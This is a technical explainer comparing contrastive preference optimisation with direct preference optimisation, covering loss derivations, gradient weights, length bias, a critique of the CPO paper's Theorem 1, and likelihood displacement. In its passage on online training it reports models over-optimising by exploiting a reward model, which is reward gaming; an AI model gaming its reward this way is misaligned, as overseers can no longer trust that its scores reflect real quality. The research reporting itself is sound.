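# Contrastive preference optimisation with a sigmoid loss and label smoothing, compared with direct preference optimisation

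## Preference pairs, the sigmoid loss and direct preference optimisation

Contrastive preference optimisation (CPO) fine-tunes a language model on pairs of answers to the same prompt, with one answer in each pair labelled as better. Xu, Sharaf and colleagues (2024) introduced it for machine translation in *Contrastive Preference Optimization*. They started from direct preference optimisation (DPO), which Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023) had proposed in *Direct Preference Optimization* as a simpler substitute for reinforcement learning from human feedback. CPO keeps DPO's sigmoid loss, drops the frozen reference model that DPO uses for comparison, and adds a term that raises the likelihood of the better answer. It is different from contrastive preference learning, which Hejna, Rafailov and colleagues (2023) derived from a regret-based model of human judgment and tested on robot control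 in *Contrastive Preference Learning*. It is also different from constrained policy optimisation, an older reinforcement-learning algorithm with the same initials.

### The log-probability of an answer

A language model produces text one token at a time, a token being a word or a piece of one. At each step it gives a probability to every token in its vocabulary, conditional on the prompt and on the text so far. The probability of a whole answer y to a prompt x is the product of these step probabilities. Products of hundreds of small numbers are awkward to handle, so the field works with natural logarithms, which turn the product into a sum:

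log π_θ(y|x) = log p_1 + log p_2 + … + log p_n

Here p_i is the probability of the i-th token given everything before it. The policy π_θ is the model being trained, a name taken from reinforcement learning, and θ is its weights.

Each token's log-probability is zero or negative, so an extra token can only lower the sum or leave it unchanged. Twenty tokens with probability 0.5 each give a sum of −13.9, which is a probability of about one in a million, and forty give −27.7. Longer answers therefore usually score lower, whatever their quality. *SimPO* (Meng, Xia and Chen, 2024) treats this length bias as a defect and divides the sum by the number of tokens to counter it. The original versions of DPO and CPO use the plain sum.

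Supervised fine-tuning is the usual way to adapt such a model to a task. It minimises the average of −log π_θ(y|x) over a collection of prompts x with good answers y. The loss includes no bad answers, so they lose probability only because the good ones gain it. Xu and colleagues argued that, in translation, this method limits the model to the quality of its data and has no mechanism for rejecting a translation that is nearly right.

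A preference pair supplies the missing comparison. It consists of a prompt x, a preferred answer y_w and a dispreferred answer y_l (w and l for winner and loser). Hugging Face's *DPO Trainer*, the documentation page of a software tool for this kind of training, has a minimal example: the prompt "The sky is", with "blue." preferred to "green." If a policy gives "blue." a probability of 0.40 and "green." 0.10, the log-probability gap between them is

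Δ = log π_θ(y_w|x) − log π_θ(y_l|x) = log 4 ≈ 1.39.

Labels can come from people or automatic scorers. Rafailov and colleagues used human judgments for summaries and dialogue, and a sentiment classifier for film reviews. Either way, the label records only which answer was preferred, not by how much or how many other judges would have agreed. Much of the trouble with these losses comes from this missing information.

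### Why the loss is a sigmoid

Turning labels into a loss takes some model of where labels come from. The usual choice is the Bradley–Terry model, which Bradley and Terry published in 1952 for paired comparisons in general. It supposes that each answer has a hidden numerical score, its reward r, and that the better-scoring answer wins more often, though not always:

P(y_w preferred) = exp(r_w) / (exp(r_w) + exp(r_l)) = σ(r_w − r_l)

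The function σ(t) = 1/(1 + exp(−t)) is the sigmoid, and dividing the top and bottom of the fraction by exp(r_w) gives the right-hand form. The probability is 0.5 when the two rewards are equal, 0.73 when r_w is higher by 1, and 0.88 when it is higher by 2. Adding the same constant to both rewards does not change the probability.

Maximum likelihood estimates the unobserved rewards by choosing those that make the recorded labels most probable. If the pairs are independent, the probability of the labels is the product of σ(r_w − r_l) over all pairs. Taking the negative logarithm turns this product into a sum to minimise, in which each pair contributes −log σ(r_w − r_l). This is the logistic regression loss with the reward difference as its input. Wills, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Statistical Learning Theory for Direct Preference Optimization*, analyse DPO in these terms, as a binary prediction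 of which answer won.

The Bradley–Terry assumption restricts which preferences the model can represent. Suppose A beats B 73% of the time and B beats C 73% of the time. The rewards differ by 1 in each pair, so A's reward exceeds C's by 2, and the model must predict that A beats C 88% of the time. Real judges may prefer A to C at a different rate. Wills and colleagues show that a larger network does not remove the misfit when preferences violate this additivity, and that violations can occur even when judges rank all the answers in a consistent order. CPO inherits the restriction with the loss, because it also scores each answer separately and compares the scores by subtraction.

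### From a reward to a policy

Before DPO the standard recipe had two stages. Developers fitted a separate reward model to the pairs, with the loss just derived, and then used reinforcement learning to move the policy towards answers with high reward, while a penalty held it near its starting point. The reinforcement-learning stage looks for the policy that maximises

average of r(x, y) − β KL(π_θ ‖ π_ref),

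where the average runs over prompts and over the answers that the policy itself generates. The reference model π_ref is a frozen model, usually the checkpoint that supervised fine-tuning produced. The KL divergence measures how far apart two distributions lie. It is the average of log(π_θ/π_ref) over the policy's own answers, and it is zero only when the two distributions agree. The number β sets the price of moving away.

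On paper the problem has an exact solution. Write out the KL divergence and divide the whole objective by −β, and the task becomes to minimise the average of log(π_θ/π_ref) − r/β. Up to a constant, that quantity is again a KL divergence, this time between the policy and the distribution

π_r(y|x) = π_ref(y|x) exp(r(x, y)/β) / Z(x),

so the minimum lies where the policy equals π_r. The best policy, in other words, takes each probability from the reference model and multiplies it by exp(r/β), after which Z(x) rescales everything to sum to 1. A reward lead of 1 multiplies the odds between two answers by 2.7 when β is 1, and by about 22,000 when β is 0.1. The obstacle is Z(x), a sum over every possible answer, which is too expensive to estimate well. For that reason the formula was hard to use directly.

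Rafailov and colleagues got round the obstacle by solving the same equation for the reward:

r(x, y) = β log(π_r(y|x)/π_ref(y|x)) + β log Z(x)

Bradley–Terry needs only the difference between two rewards for the same prompt. The term β log Z(x) is identical in both, and it cancels. Putting the policy in training in place of π_r, and the difference into −log σ, gives the DPO loss for one pair:

L_DPO = −log σ(z), with z = β [log(π_θ(y_w|x)/π_ref(y_w|x)) − log(π_θ(y_l|x)/π_ref(y_l|x))]

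Training minimises the average of this loss over the dataset. It requires only the log-probabilities of the two recorded answers under the model being trained and the reference model, with no reward model or reinforcement learning. Rafailov and colleagues also prove that, under mild conditions, the substitution can represent any reward function, up to a shift that depends only on the prompt and so does not affect comparisons. The loss has no explicit KL penalty, but *A Survey of Direct Preference Optimization* (2025) describes the penalty as implicit in the use of the reference model.

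The scaled margin can be written as z = β(Δ − Δ_ref), where Δ_ref is the log-probability gap under the reference model. DPO thus measures how far the policy's gap has moved from the reference model's. When training starts from the reference model, z is 0 for every pair and the loss is log 2, or 0.693, whichever answer is more probable. If a pair has a reference gap of −5, the worse answer starts about 150 times as probable as the better one. If training brings the gap to −2, then with β = 0.1, z is 0.3 and the loss falls to 0.554. The pair now counts as correctly ordered under DPO, although the worse answer is still about seven times as probable. Such cases are common. Meng and colleagues found that, after DPO training, the preferred answer had the higher log-probability per token in only about half of the training pairs.

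DPO nevertheless did well in its first tests. Rafailov and colleagues report that, with GPT-4 as the judge, its summaries of Reddit posts beat human-written ones about 61% of the time, compared with 57% for PPO, the usual reinforcement-learning algorithm, both at a sampling temperature of 0. Their largest models had 6 billion parameters, which is small by present standards. The sigmoid loss is still the default in Hugging Face's trainer.

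### Which pairs move the policy most

The derivative of −log σ(z) with respect to z is −σ(−z). Since z depends on the policy's two log-probabilities through the factor β, a step of gradient descent on one pair moves the weights in the direction

β σ(−z) [∇ log π_θ(y_w|x) − ∇ log π_θ(y_l|x)].

The term in brackets is the direction that raises the probability of the preferred answer and lowers that of the dispreferred one, and σ(−z) scales the step. Because σ(−z) = 1 − σ(z), this weight is also the probability that the label is reversed when the policy is read as a Bradley–Terry model.

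| Scaled margin z | σ(z) | Loss −log σ(z) | Gradient weight σ(−z) |
|---|---|---|---|
| −4 | 0.018 | 4.018 | 0.982 |
| −2 | 0.119 | 2.127 | 0.881 |
| 0 | 0.500 | 0.693 | 0.500 |
| 2 | 0.881 | 0.127 | 0.119 |
| 4 | 0.982 | 0.018 | 0.018 |
| 8 | 0.9997 | 0.0003 | 0.0003 |

The loss gives the most weight to badly ranked pairs. A pair at z = −4 gets about 55 times the weight of a pair at z = 4. Rafailov and colleagues consider this weighting important. For comparison, they tried unlikelihood training, which raises log π_θ(y_w|x) and lowers log π_θ(y_l|x) without any such weight. On the summarisation task, the model's output degenerated into long strings of the word "when", which they attribute to lowering likelihood without a constraint.

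The weighting is a problem when labels are wrong. If the policy orders a pair correctly but an annotator mislabelled it, the pair has the same negative z, and receives the same large weight, as one the policy gets wrong. *Uncertainty-Penalized Direct Preference Optimization* (2024) argues that in DPO, mislabelled pairs probably fall where the policy's ratio of preferred to dispreferred probability is low relative to the reference model's, and that updates are strong there.

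### No finite minimum

The loss in the table shrinks quickly but never reaches zero. The loss is −log σ(z) = log(1 + exp(−z)), and its slope, −σ(−z), is negative at every z. Increasing the margin therefore always lowers the loss, and no finite margin minimises it. This holds for any hard label, meaning one that training treats as certain, even when the judgment behind it was close to a coin toss. In these losses, overconfidence means that training continues to reward a wider margin after the margin has exceeded what the evidence for the preference supports.

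The sigmoid loss has a finite best margin z when judges disagree about a pair and the labels reflect how often they disagree. Let η be the probability that a judge prefers y_w. The expected loss over judges is −η log σ(z) − (1 − η) log σ(−z), and Wills and colleagues restate the standard result that its minimum lies at z = log(η/(1 − η)). This is 2.2 for η = 0.9 and 4.6 for η = 0.99, and it is infinite only for η = 1. If ten people judged the same pair and nine preferred y_w, the dataset would hold nine copies of the pair in that order and one reversed, and the best margin for the pair would be 2.2.

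Fisch, Zayats and colleagues (2024) point out in *Robust Preference Optimization through Reward Model Distillation* that in many practical cases each pair has only one annotation, or at most a few, while the policy can have billions of parameters. With one label, the observed share preferring y_w is 1, whatever η is. They work through an idealised case in which no answer appears in more than one pair and each answer has its own free parameter. At every global minimum of the DPO loss, the odds of y_w over y_l, relative to the reference model, then go to infinity for any β above zero. Changing β affects only how fast the optimiser approaches that limit.

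That result makes an implicit KL penalty much less reassuring. In the original problem, β restrains the policy because the reward is finite. A reward fitted to hard labels has no upper limit, so no fixed β can restrain the policy. Fisch and colleagues, following an earlier argument by Azar and colleagues, trace the problem to the Bradley–Terry model, under which a preference of probability 1 implies an infinite difference in reward. The optimal policy then gives the dispreferred answer zero probability. The preferred answer need not become more likely, because the minima in their idealised case include policies that give nearly all their probability to answers that do not appear in the data.

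Training stops far short of infinity because optimisers take a limited number of small steps, pairs share parameters, and the gradient weight falls to 0.0003 at z = 8. With β = 0.1, reaching z = 8 means moving the log-probability gap by 80, which multiplies the odds between the two answers by about 5 × 10^34. Spread over a hundred tokens, that is less than 1 per token, so the change is less extreme than it sounds. The lack of a finite minimum is probably best understood as a steady pressure in one direction, and the harm it does will depend on how many labels are wrong and how long training lasts. Stopping early limits the damage without changing the target, whereas label smoothing makes the target finite by training towards a probability of 1 − ε instead of 1.

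## The preference term: comparing answers without a reference model

Xu and colleagues remove the reference model from DPO's loss by supposing that it is a uniform distribution U, which gives every answer the same probability. The two reference probabilities then cancel, Δ_ref is zero, and DPO's scaled margin z = β(Δ − Δ_ref) reduces to βΔ. What remains is CPO's preference term, which for one pair is

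L_prefer = −log σ(βΔ) = −log σ(β log π_θ(y_w|x) − β log π_θ(y_l|x)).

For this to hold, U must be uniform over whole answers, for example over all token sequences up to some maximum length. A model that draws each token uniformly from the vocabulary does not meet this condition, because it gives longer answers lower probabilities. With a 32,000-token vocabulary, each token adds −10.4 to an answer's log-probability. If the preferred answer is five tokens longer, Δ_ref is −52, and at β = 0.1 the DPO margin is 5.2 higher than βΔ. *AlphaDPO* (2024) describes SimPO as DPO with a reference that is uniform over the vocabulary. That works for SimPO, which averages log-probabilities over tokens, because the reference's average is −10.4 for every answer and so cancels. CPO sums log-probabilities instead, so a token-by-token uniform reference cancels only when the two answers have the same length.

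A uniform reference also changes the reinforcement-learning problem behind the loss. The KL divergence from a uniform distribution is a constant minus the policy's entropy, which measures how widely the policy spreads its probability. A penalty for moving away from U is therefore a bonus for entropy. Liu, Liu and Cohan (2024), in *Understanding Reference Policies in Direct Preference Optimization*, prove that training on the preference term is equivalent to maximising reward plus β times entropy. Çağatan and Akgün (2025), in *Failure Modes of Maximum Entropy RLHF*, derive the core of SimPO from the same problem. Its best policy is

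π_r(y|x) = exp(r(x, y)/β) / Z(x).

DPO's version of this formula has π_ref as an extra factor, which keeps nonsense improbable unless its reward is very large. With a uniform reference, only the reward separates a fluent answer from a random string, and the preference pairs contain few random strings. In practice, CPO gets its fluency from the checkpoint where training starts, but the preference term does not refer to that checkpoint.

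### Three pairs at the first training step

For the same β, the two margins on any pair differ by a fixed amount:

z_CPO = z_DPO + β[log π_ref(y_w|x) − log π_ref(y_l|x)] = z_DPO + βΔ_ref

*Why Alignment Must Precede Distillation* (2025) splits the DPO loss in the same way, into a log-ratio that training can change and an offset for each example that the reference model fixes. Since the offset does not depend on the weights θ, both losses move a pair's log-probabilities in the same direction, raising log π_θ(y_w|x) and lowering log π_θ(y_l|x). Their gradients differ in size unless Δ_ref is zero, meaning that the reference model gives both answers the same probability.

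Three invented pairs show the size of the difference. Suppose β is 0.1 and training has just started, so the policy still equals the reference model.

| Pair | log π(y_w) | log π(y_l) | Gap Δ | CPO margin | CPO loss | CPO weight | DPO weight |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | −40 | −60 | 20 | 2 | 0.127 | 0.119 | 0.5 |
| B | −60 | −40 | −20 | −2 | 2.127 | 0.881 | 0.5 |
| C | −40 | −90 | 50 | 5 | 0.007 | 0.007 | 0.5 |

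DPO gives the three pairs equal weight, because the policy has not yet changed on any of them. CPO gives B, where the starting model ranks the answers wrongly, about seven times the weight of A and 130 times the weight of C. Compared with DPO, it raises B's weight by three quarters and almost removes C from the update.

The difference persists as training goes on. Suppose that each pair keeps moving until its weight has fallen to 0.119, which happens at a margin of 2. DPO widens every gap by 20, so A ends at 40, B at 0 and C at 70. CPO widens only B's gap, by 40 to reach 20, because A starts at 20 and C is already above it. DPO's target is therefore a fixed change from the starting model, while CPO's is a fixed gap wherever the model started.

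The case for CPO's version is that the trained policy generates answers from its own probabilities, without the reference model. DPO can reduce its weight on a pair while the worse answer is still the more probable, as in the earlier example with a reference gap of −5. Yuan, Yu and colleagues (2026) call this premature satisfaction in *Mitigating Mismatch within Reference-based Preference Optimization*. With β = 1, a reference gap of −3 and a policy gap of −1, they put DPO's weight at 0.119. CPO's preference term would give the same pair a weight of 0.731.

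*Conditional Equivalence of DPO and RLHF* (2026) treats the same behaviour as a failure mode of DPO and adds a constraint to rule it out. (The resulting method, constrained preference optimisation, is also abbreviated CPO but is unrelated to Xu's loss.) According to the paper, the theoretical equivalence between DPO and reinforcement learning from human feedback assumes that the optimal reinforcement-learning policy prefers the answers that people preferred. This assumption often fails in practice, and a strong pull towards the reference model can make it fail.

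Pairs like B are common. Liu and colleagues tested two supervised fine-tuned 7-billion-parameter models on the validation set of UltraFeedback, about 64,000 chat pairs scored by GPT-4. The models gave the preferred answer the higher probability in only 43.5% and 43.9% of pairs. Yuan and colleagues tested models based on Llama-3-8B on the training set, and even one already trained for preferences with SimPO had a negative gap on about 45% of pairs.

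So on chat data, CPO's extra weight falls on roughly half the dataset. Whether that helps depends on why the starting model disagrees with the label. The extra weight is appropriate if the model is wrong, but the model may be right about a pair that an annotator mislabelled. Yuan and colleagues concede that their method, which gives pairs like B the same weight as CPO does, may amplify label noise compared with DPO when the reference model correctly disagrees with a wrong label. Negative gaps also commonly arise because the preferred answer is longer.

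### Answer length

Suppose every token in pair B has a log-probability of −1. The preferred answer then has 60 tokens and the dispreferred one 40, so the gap of −20 comes entirely from length. In DPO, this contribution appears in both Δ and Δ_ref and cancels at the start of training, but in CPO it stays in the margin, and the pair counts as badly misranked.

If the shorter answer's probability stays fixed, training must raise the longer answer's average log-probability per token from −1 to −0.67 to make the two equally probable. This raises a typical token's probability from 0.37 to 0.51. The preference term still rewards increases beyond that point.

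Pair A, the mirror image of pair B, has a 40-token answer preferred to a 60-token one. It gets a weight of 0.119, against 0.881 for B. If a dataset held equal numbers of the two kinds, the pairs in which the longer answer is preferred would count more than seven times as much in the first update, even though the labels show no overall preference for length. A summed log-probability favours short answers, and the loss gives the most weight to the pairs that contradict that bias. The likely result is a policy that writes longer answers.

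Experiments with the bare preference term fit this account. Liu and colleagues trained a Mistral 7B chat model on UltraFeedback with −log σ(βΔ) and no likelihood term. Its outputs averaged 745 in length, compared with 359 after DPO and 205 before preference training. They traced much of the change to the token that ends an answer. The reference-free loss gave that token more extreme probabilities than DPO did, with less distinction between preferred and dispreferred answers. DPO lengthened outputs too, so the reference model reduces the problem but doesn't remove it. Çağatan and Akgün likewise argue that a loss on raw log-likelihoods is prone to severe length exploitation, and that this is why SimPO needs to divide by length.

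Length matters more as answers get longer. If two chat answers differ by 100 tokens with a log-probability of −1 each, the length difference alone contributes 10 or −10 to the margin at β = 0.1, and the weight is close to 0 or 1 regardless of the quality of the writing. Two translations of the same sentence usually have similar lengths, so the preference term probably suits translation, the task Xu and colleagues designed it for, better than open-ended chat.

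### What Theorem 1 proves

A uniform distribution is a strange model of language, and setting π_ref to U needs some justification beyond convenience. Xu and colleagues offer a theorem. They take as the reference an ideal policy π_w that matches the true distribution of preferred answers. They acknowledge that this differs from the usual practice, in which the reference is the starting checkpoint, and that nobody has access to π_w. Their Theorem 1 states that, for some constant C,

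L(π_θ; π_w) + C ≤ L(π_θ; U).

The left side of the inequality is the DPO loss with the ideal reference, and the right side is the preference term. If the inequality holds, lowering the preference term also lowers an upper bound on that DPO loss. For this reason, Xu and colleagues call the approximation effective.

The proof is short. It sets π_w(y_w|x) = 1 for every recorded pair, on the grounds that the ideal policy reproduces the preferred data perfectly, and allows q = π_w(y_l|x) to lie anywhere between 0 and 1. Writing z for βΔ, the DPO loss on one pair is then

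−log σ(z + β log q) = log(1 + e^(−z) q^(−β)).

The term β log q does not depend on the policy, so adding it to the loss does not change the gradient. Its average over the data is the constant C. With this term added, the loss becomes log(q^β + e^(−z)). Since q is at most 1, the new loss is at most log(1 + e^(−z)), which is the preference term.

The first step fails because the probabilities of all possible answers to a prompt sum to 1. If π_w gives y_w a probability of 1, every other answer, including y_l, has a probability of 0. So q must be 0, rather than any value between 0 and 1, and both log q and C are minus infinity. The DPO loss with this reference is then plus infinity for every policy, and the left side of the theorem is infinity minus infinity.

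Letting q approach 0 rescues an inequality of sorts. The q^β term vanishes, and what survives is

log(1 + e^(−z)) ≥ −z.

This holds for every z, but the right-hand side is now −βΔ, which is no longer a DPO loss. It falls without limit as the gap widens and gives every pair the same gradient weight, which is close to the unweighted unlikelihood training that Rafailov and colleagues tried, with degenerate results. The inequality has no bearing on DPO with an ordinary reference model, the method CPO replaces.

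This objection comes from an elementary check of the proof, not from a published critique. Two searches found no published criticism of Theorem 1, but that is too little searching to conclude that none exists. Later work has accepted the claim. *InPars+* (Krastev, Hamar and colleagues, 2025), which used CPO to train a generator of search queries, presents CPO as an approximation to DPO that minimises an upper bound.

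A finite bound for an ordinary reference model is in fact easy to get. Shifting the input of −log σ by some amount changes the loss by at most that amount, so on every pair

L_DPO ≤ L_prefer + max(0, βΔ_ref).

The same argument gives a bound in the other direction, L_prefer ≤ L_DPO + max(0, −βΔ_ref), but both bounds are loose. On pair C the first bound gives 0.693 ≤ 0.007 + 5, which is too far above the actual loss to constrain it much. The approximation is good when βΔ_ref is small on most pairs, as the identity already implies, and no theorem can guarantee that the two losses are close when it is large.

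Xu and colleagues' practical argument is stronger. They trained the same 13-billion-parameter translation model with CPO and with DPO plus the same likelihood term, so the two runs differed only in the reference model. On XCOMET, an automatic scorer of translations, CPO scored 89.11 for translation into English and 94.05 for translation out of English, while the DPO version scored 89.05 and 93.53. Both differences are well below 1.24 points, which Xu and colleagues take as the difference that human judges would confirm about 80% of the time. They read the result as evidence that the preference term approximates DPO successfully.

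This comparison shows that dropping the reference model did not lower scores in the paper's setting. It is weaker evidence that the two preference losses behave alike, because both runs included the likelihood term, and adding that term accounted for most of the improvement over plain DPO, which scored 86.58 and 92.25.

### Memory and computation

Xu and colleagues' first criticism of DPO was that it holds two models, the policy and the reference, and runs both on every answer. They report that DPO needs twice as much memory and twice as much forward computation per token as CPO, and Krastev and colleagues repeat the claim.

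Those ratios apply to the simplest way of running DPO. The reference model is frozen and the dataset is fixed, so the reference log-probabilities never change. A developer can compute them once before training, store two numbers per pair, and unload the reference model. The reference model must still process the dataset once, so in a single-epoch run (one pass through the dataset) this saves memory but no computation. Over three epochs, it removes two thirds of the reference model's forward passes.

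Adapters can also remove the need for a second copy of the model. An adapter is a small set of trainable weights added to a frozen model, and LoRA is the most common kind. If the adapter is new when preference training begins, switching it off turns the policy back into the reference model. Hugging Face's DPO trainer supports both this method and stored log-probabilities.

Xu and colleagues trained only 12 million LoRA weights on a model of 13 billion parameters. With DPO, the policy and the reference could have shared the frozen weights, and a saved copy of the 12 million starting LoRA values would have been enough to reconstruct the reference. Switching off the adapters might not have recovered it, because the starting checkpoint already included LoRA training. DPO would have needed about 0.1% more memory for weights and an extra forward pass.

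The saving is also less than half when all the weights are trainable. A common estimate for full fine-tuning with the Adam optimiser is 16 bytes per weight, covering the weights, their gradients and the optimiser's records. A frozen 16-bit reference model adds 2 bytes per weight, or an eighth, before counting the intermediate values that a forward pass stores. A backward pass takes roughly twice as much computation as a forward pass, so a DPO step takes about as much as four forward passes, three for the policy and one for the reference, while a CPO step takes about three. CPO still uses fewer resources and is simpler to run, since it needs no reference model to store or precompute. But this saving alone is a modest reason to choose CPO if the reference model improves the result.

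### Training without the anchor

With hard labels, CPO's preference term, like DPO's loss, keeps falling as the gap grows and never reaches a minimum. The reference model affects which pairs move first and how far they have moved when training stops. In DPO, the weight on a pair shrinks as the policy moves from its starting point in the preferred direction. In CPO, the weight depends only on the current gap, so a pair like B can move twice as far before its weight shrinks much.

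Liu and colleagues ran the most direct test of how much removing the reference model hurts performance. In their experiment on the Mistral model, they removed the reference model and put nothing in its place. They scored the models on AlpacaEval 2, where GPT-4 compares a model's answers with its own, and a correction reduces GPT-4's bias towards long answers. They chose the best β separately for each loss.

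| Training | AlpacaEval 2 score | Preferred answer more probable | Best β |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (starting model) | 7.57 | 43.5% | – |
| DPO | 16.25 | 60.5% | 0.01 |
| Preference term alone | 12.84 | 69.7% | 100 |

Training with the preference term alone improved the model about 60% as much as DPO did. As the term's supporters claim, the resulting model ranked more validation pairs correctly by absolute probability than the DPO model, but its answers were worse. How accurately a model ranks two given answers is evidently a poor guide to what it will write when any answer is possible.

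The best value of β, 100, is strikingly large. At that value, a gap of just 0.1 in the right direction gives a margin of 10 and a weight near zero, while the same gap in the wrong direction gives a weight near one. The loss therefore acts almost entirely on misranked pairs. Liu and colleagues suggest that the large β helps because it rewards entropy and so prevents degeneration. The low weight on correctly ranked pairs may matter as much, because it limits how far the policy moves, as the reference model does in direct preference optimisation.

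Some of DPO's lead came from careful tuning. With β = 0.1, the value used in earlier work, it scored 14.03, only 1.2 points above the preference term. Lowering β to 0.01 weakened the constraint to stay close to the reference model and improved the score, but at 0.005 the score fell to 12.36, and a second model, Tulu 2, degenerated. The best setting in these experiments was a weaker constraint than developers were then using. These results come from models of about 7 billion parameters and one benchmark with an automatic judge.

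A reference model can also contribute information of its own, which may help or hurt the result, and a uniform reference removes both possibilities. When Liu and colleagues used a stronger related model, Mistral-7B-Instruct-v0.2, as the reference for the Mistral model, the DPO score rose from 16.25 to 20.25. The same reference lowered Tulu 2's score from 10.46 to 7.85, which they attribute to a lack of similarity between the two models.

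Yuan and colleagues' method, HyPO, uses the reference model only where it agrees with the label. It replaces Δ_ref with max(0, Δ_ref), so at the first step pairs A and C would get DPO's weight of 0.5 and pair B would get CPO's 0.881. They trained a Llama-3-8B model with each of HyPO and DPO, using the same starting checkpoint and settings, and HyPO's answers won 55.9% of the direct comparisons. This suggests that the reference model hurts training on pairs like B. It is less clear whether it helps on pairs like A and C, because they did not run the preference term alone under the same conditions.

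The risk of training without a reference model is clearer in online training, where the policy generates new answers and a reward model scores them. Çağatan and Akgün trained models of 1, 2.8 and 6.9 billion parameters to summarise Reddit posts, replacing the usual KL penalty with an entropy bonus. At a learning rate that works well with the penalty, all three models quickly over-optimised, exploiting the reward model at the expense of summary quality. At lower rates the smallest and largest models were stable, but the 2.8-billion-parameter model still did not improve on its starting point. The bonus did not seem to explain the smallest model's stability, since that model did about as well with the bonus set to zero. These were single runs, so the uneven pattern across sizes could be partly due to chance.

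CPO is less exposed, because it trains on a fixed set of answers and has no reward model to exploit. Çağatan and Akgün suspect that the fixed dataset partly explains why SimPO succeeds without a reference model. Xu and colleagues' set-up also limited how much the policy could change, since they trained for one epoch on about 22,000 pairs and updated only 0.1% of the weights. They proposed the preference term only in combination with a likelihood term, which pulls the policy towards the preferred answers and takes over part of the reference model's role.

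## The likelihood term on the preferred answer

The preference term depends only on the gap between the two answers' log-probabilities. Subtracting 5 from both leaves it unchanged, and it can fall while the preferred answer becomes less likely, as long as the dispreferred answer's log-probability falls by more. CPO's second term, −log π_θ(y_w|x), directly penalises low probability on the preferred answer.

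Pair A from the earlier example starts with log-probabilities of −40 and −60. Training can double the gap between them to 40 in different ways, two of which appear below with β = 0.1.

| Pair A | log π(y_w) | log π(y_l) | DPO loss | Preference term | Likelihood term |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start | −40 | −60 | 0.693 | 0.127 | 40 |
| Both answers fall | −45 | −85 | 0.127 | 0.018 | 45 |
| Preferred answer rises | −35 | −75 | 0.127 | 0.018 | 35 |

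In the middle row, the preferred answer has become about 150 times less likely than at the start. DPO's loss and CPO's preference term still improve by exactly as much as in the last row. Only the likelihood term differs between the two rows, by 10.

Hejna and colleagues give a smaller example with three actions. The data compare only the first two, and each wins half the time. A policy that gives the actions probabilities of 0.5, 0.5 and 0 minimises a loss that depends only on the gap between the first two log-probabilities. So does a policy with probabilities of 0.1, 0.1 and 0.8, which usually picks the action missing from the data. A likelihood term adds a penalty of 0.69 to the first policy and 2.30 to the second, whichever of the two compared actions won.

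### How training lowers the preferred answer's probability

This happens often in practice. *Unintentional Unalignment* (Razin, Malladi and colleagues, 2024) calls it likelihood displacement and cites six earlier papers, including one by Pal and colleagues, that report both probabilities falling during training. *DPO-Shift* (2025) compares models before and after DPO on test data and also finds that the probabilities of both preferred and dispreferred answers fall dramatically.

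Razin and colleagues reproduced the effect with a single prompt and answers of one token each. They trained OLMo-1B, a small open model, with DPO to prefer "No" to "Never". The probability of "No" dropped from 0.85 to 0.01 at its lowest, averaged over ten runs, and "Yes" was among the tokens whose probability rose. When they trained Llama-3-8B to prefer "Yes" to "No", the probability of "Yes" fell from 0.99 to 0.03, but it moved to variants with the same meaning, such as "yes".

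This happens because a model computes these probabilities by scoring each token with the inner product of two vectors, one for the token and one for the text so far. A training step that changes the second vector therefore changes the scores of all tokens, including those outside the pair.

In a toy model of this result, training can move the text's vector along only one dimension, where "Yes" has the coordinate 1, "No" −1 and "Never" −2. Moving up by one unit raises the score of "No", the preferred answer, by 1 relative to "Never", but it also raises the score of "Yes" by 2 relative to "No". If the probabilities start at 0.90 for "No" and 0.05 for each of the others, a move of two units changes them to 0.25 for "No", 0.002 for "Never" and 0.75 for "Yes". The odds of "No" over "Never" have risen from 18 to 133, but the model now usually answers "Yes".

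Razin and colleagues prove a general version of this. For one-token answers, the preferred token's log-probability falls faster the more closely its vector aligns with the dispreferred token's. For longer answers, they derive a similarity score from the model's internal representations of the two texts. They then trained models on sets of 512 chat pairs, with similarity scores that differed between sets. The preferred answers lost the most probability in the sets with the highest similarity and gained probability in those with the lowest. Pal and colleagues had suggested that pairs with few differences in wording caused the drop, but edit distance did not predict it in these tests.

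The theory covers losses that depend only on the gap, with or without a reference model, so it applies to CPO's preference term as well as to DPO. Translation may be especially vulnerable because both answers in a pair translate the same sentence, and Xu and colleagues deliberately chose dispreferred translations that were often good. *DPO-Shift* also identifies similarity of meaning within pairs as an important cause. However, Razin and colleagues tested chat and safety data, so applying their findings to translation is an inference.

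The damage depends on where the lost probability goes. Razin and colleagues think that displacement is often harmless in general instruction-following, because DPO and similar methods work well there. It did much more harm in their safety experiment, where they used DPO to train two chat models to refuse unsafe requests. The models had written both answers in each training pair, and in more than 70% of the pairs both answers were refusals. After training, the refusal rate on the training prompts fell from 74.4% to 33.4% for Llama-3-8B-Instruct and from 80.5% to 54.8% for Gemma-2B-IT, although the training rewarded only refusals.

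Adding a likelihood term to DPO prevented this drop, but training on only the 5% of pairs with the least similar answers raised refusal rates more. The toy model suggests one reason. With CPO's loss, β = 0.1 and the likelihood term summed as in the paper, the two terms almost cancel at the starting point. "No" stays near 0.90, but its odds over "Never" hardly change, so the likelihood term stops the displacement without helping the model tell the two answers apart.

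### From a constraint to a likelihood term

Xu and colleagues derive the term from a constraint. They minimise the preference term subject to

average of KL(π_w ‖ π_θ) < δ,

where π_w is the distribution of preferred answers and δ is a small positive number. (They write ε for this bound, but ε here means label smoothing.) The constraint is meant to keep the policy close to the preferred data.

The CPO paper credits this term to Hejna and colleagues, who call it a behaviour-cloning regulariser, after the robotics term for supervised imitation of recorded actions. Hejna and colleagues used the same kind of constraint, also with a weight of 1, in a variant of their method. Their main method instead multiplied the dispreferred behaviour's log-probability by a factor below 1, usually 0.5, before subtracting it from the preferred behaviour's. Lowering both log-probabilities by the same amount then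 increases the loss. They made this their main method because it performed best in their robot-control experiments.

A standard way to handle a constraint is to multiply it by a number λ, the Lagrange multiplier, and add it to the objective:

L_prefer + λ × average of KL(π_w ‖ π_θ)

Xu and colleagues set λ to 1. The KL divergence is the average, over answers y drawn from π_w, of

log π_w(y|x) − log π_θ(y|x).

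The first part does not depend on the policy's weights, so it has no effect on training. The recorded preferred answers serve as samples from π_w, which lets −log π_θ(y_w|x) stand in for the second part. The CPO loss for one pair is therefore

L_CPO = −log σ(βΔ) − log π_θ(y_w|x).

Xu and colleagues derive the same formula in fewer steps. They set π_w(y_w|x) = 1, as in their proof of Theorem 1, which makes the first part zero. The assumption undermines the theorem, but it doesn't affect the result here, because the longer derivation gives the same term without it.

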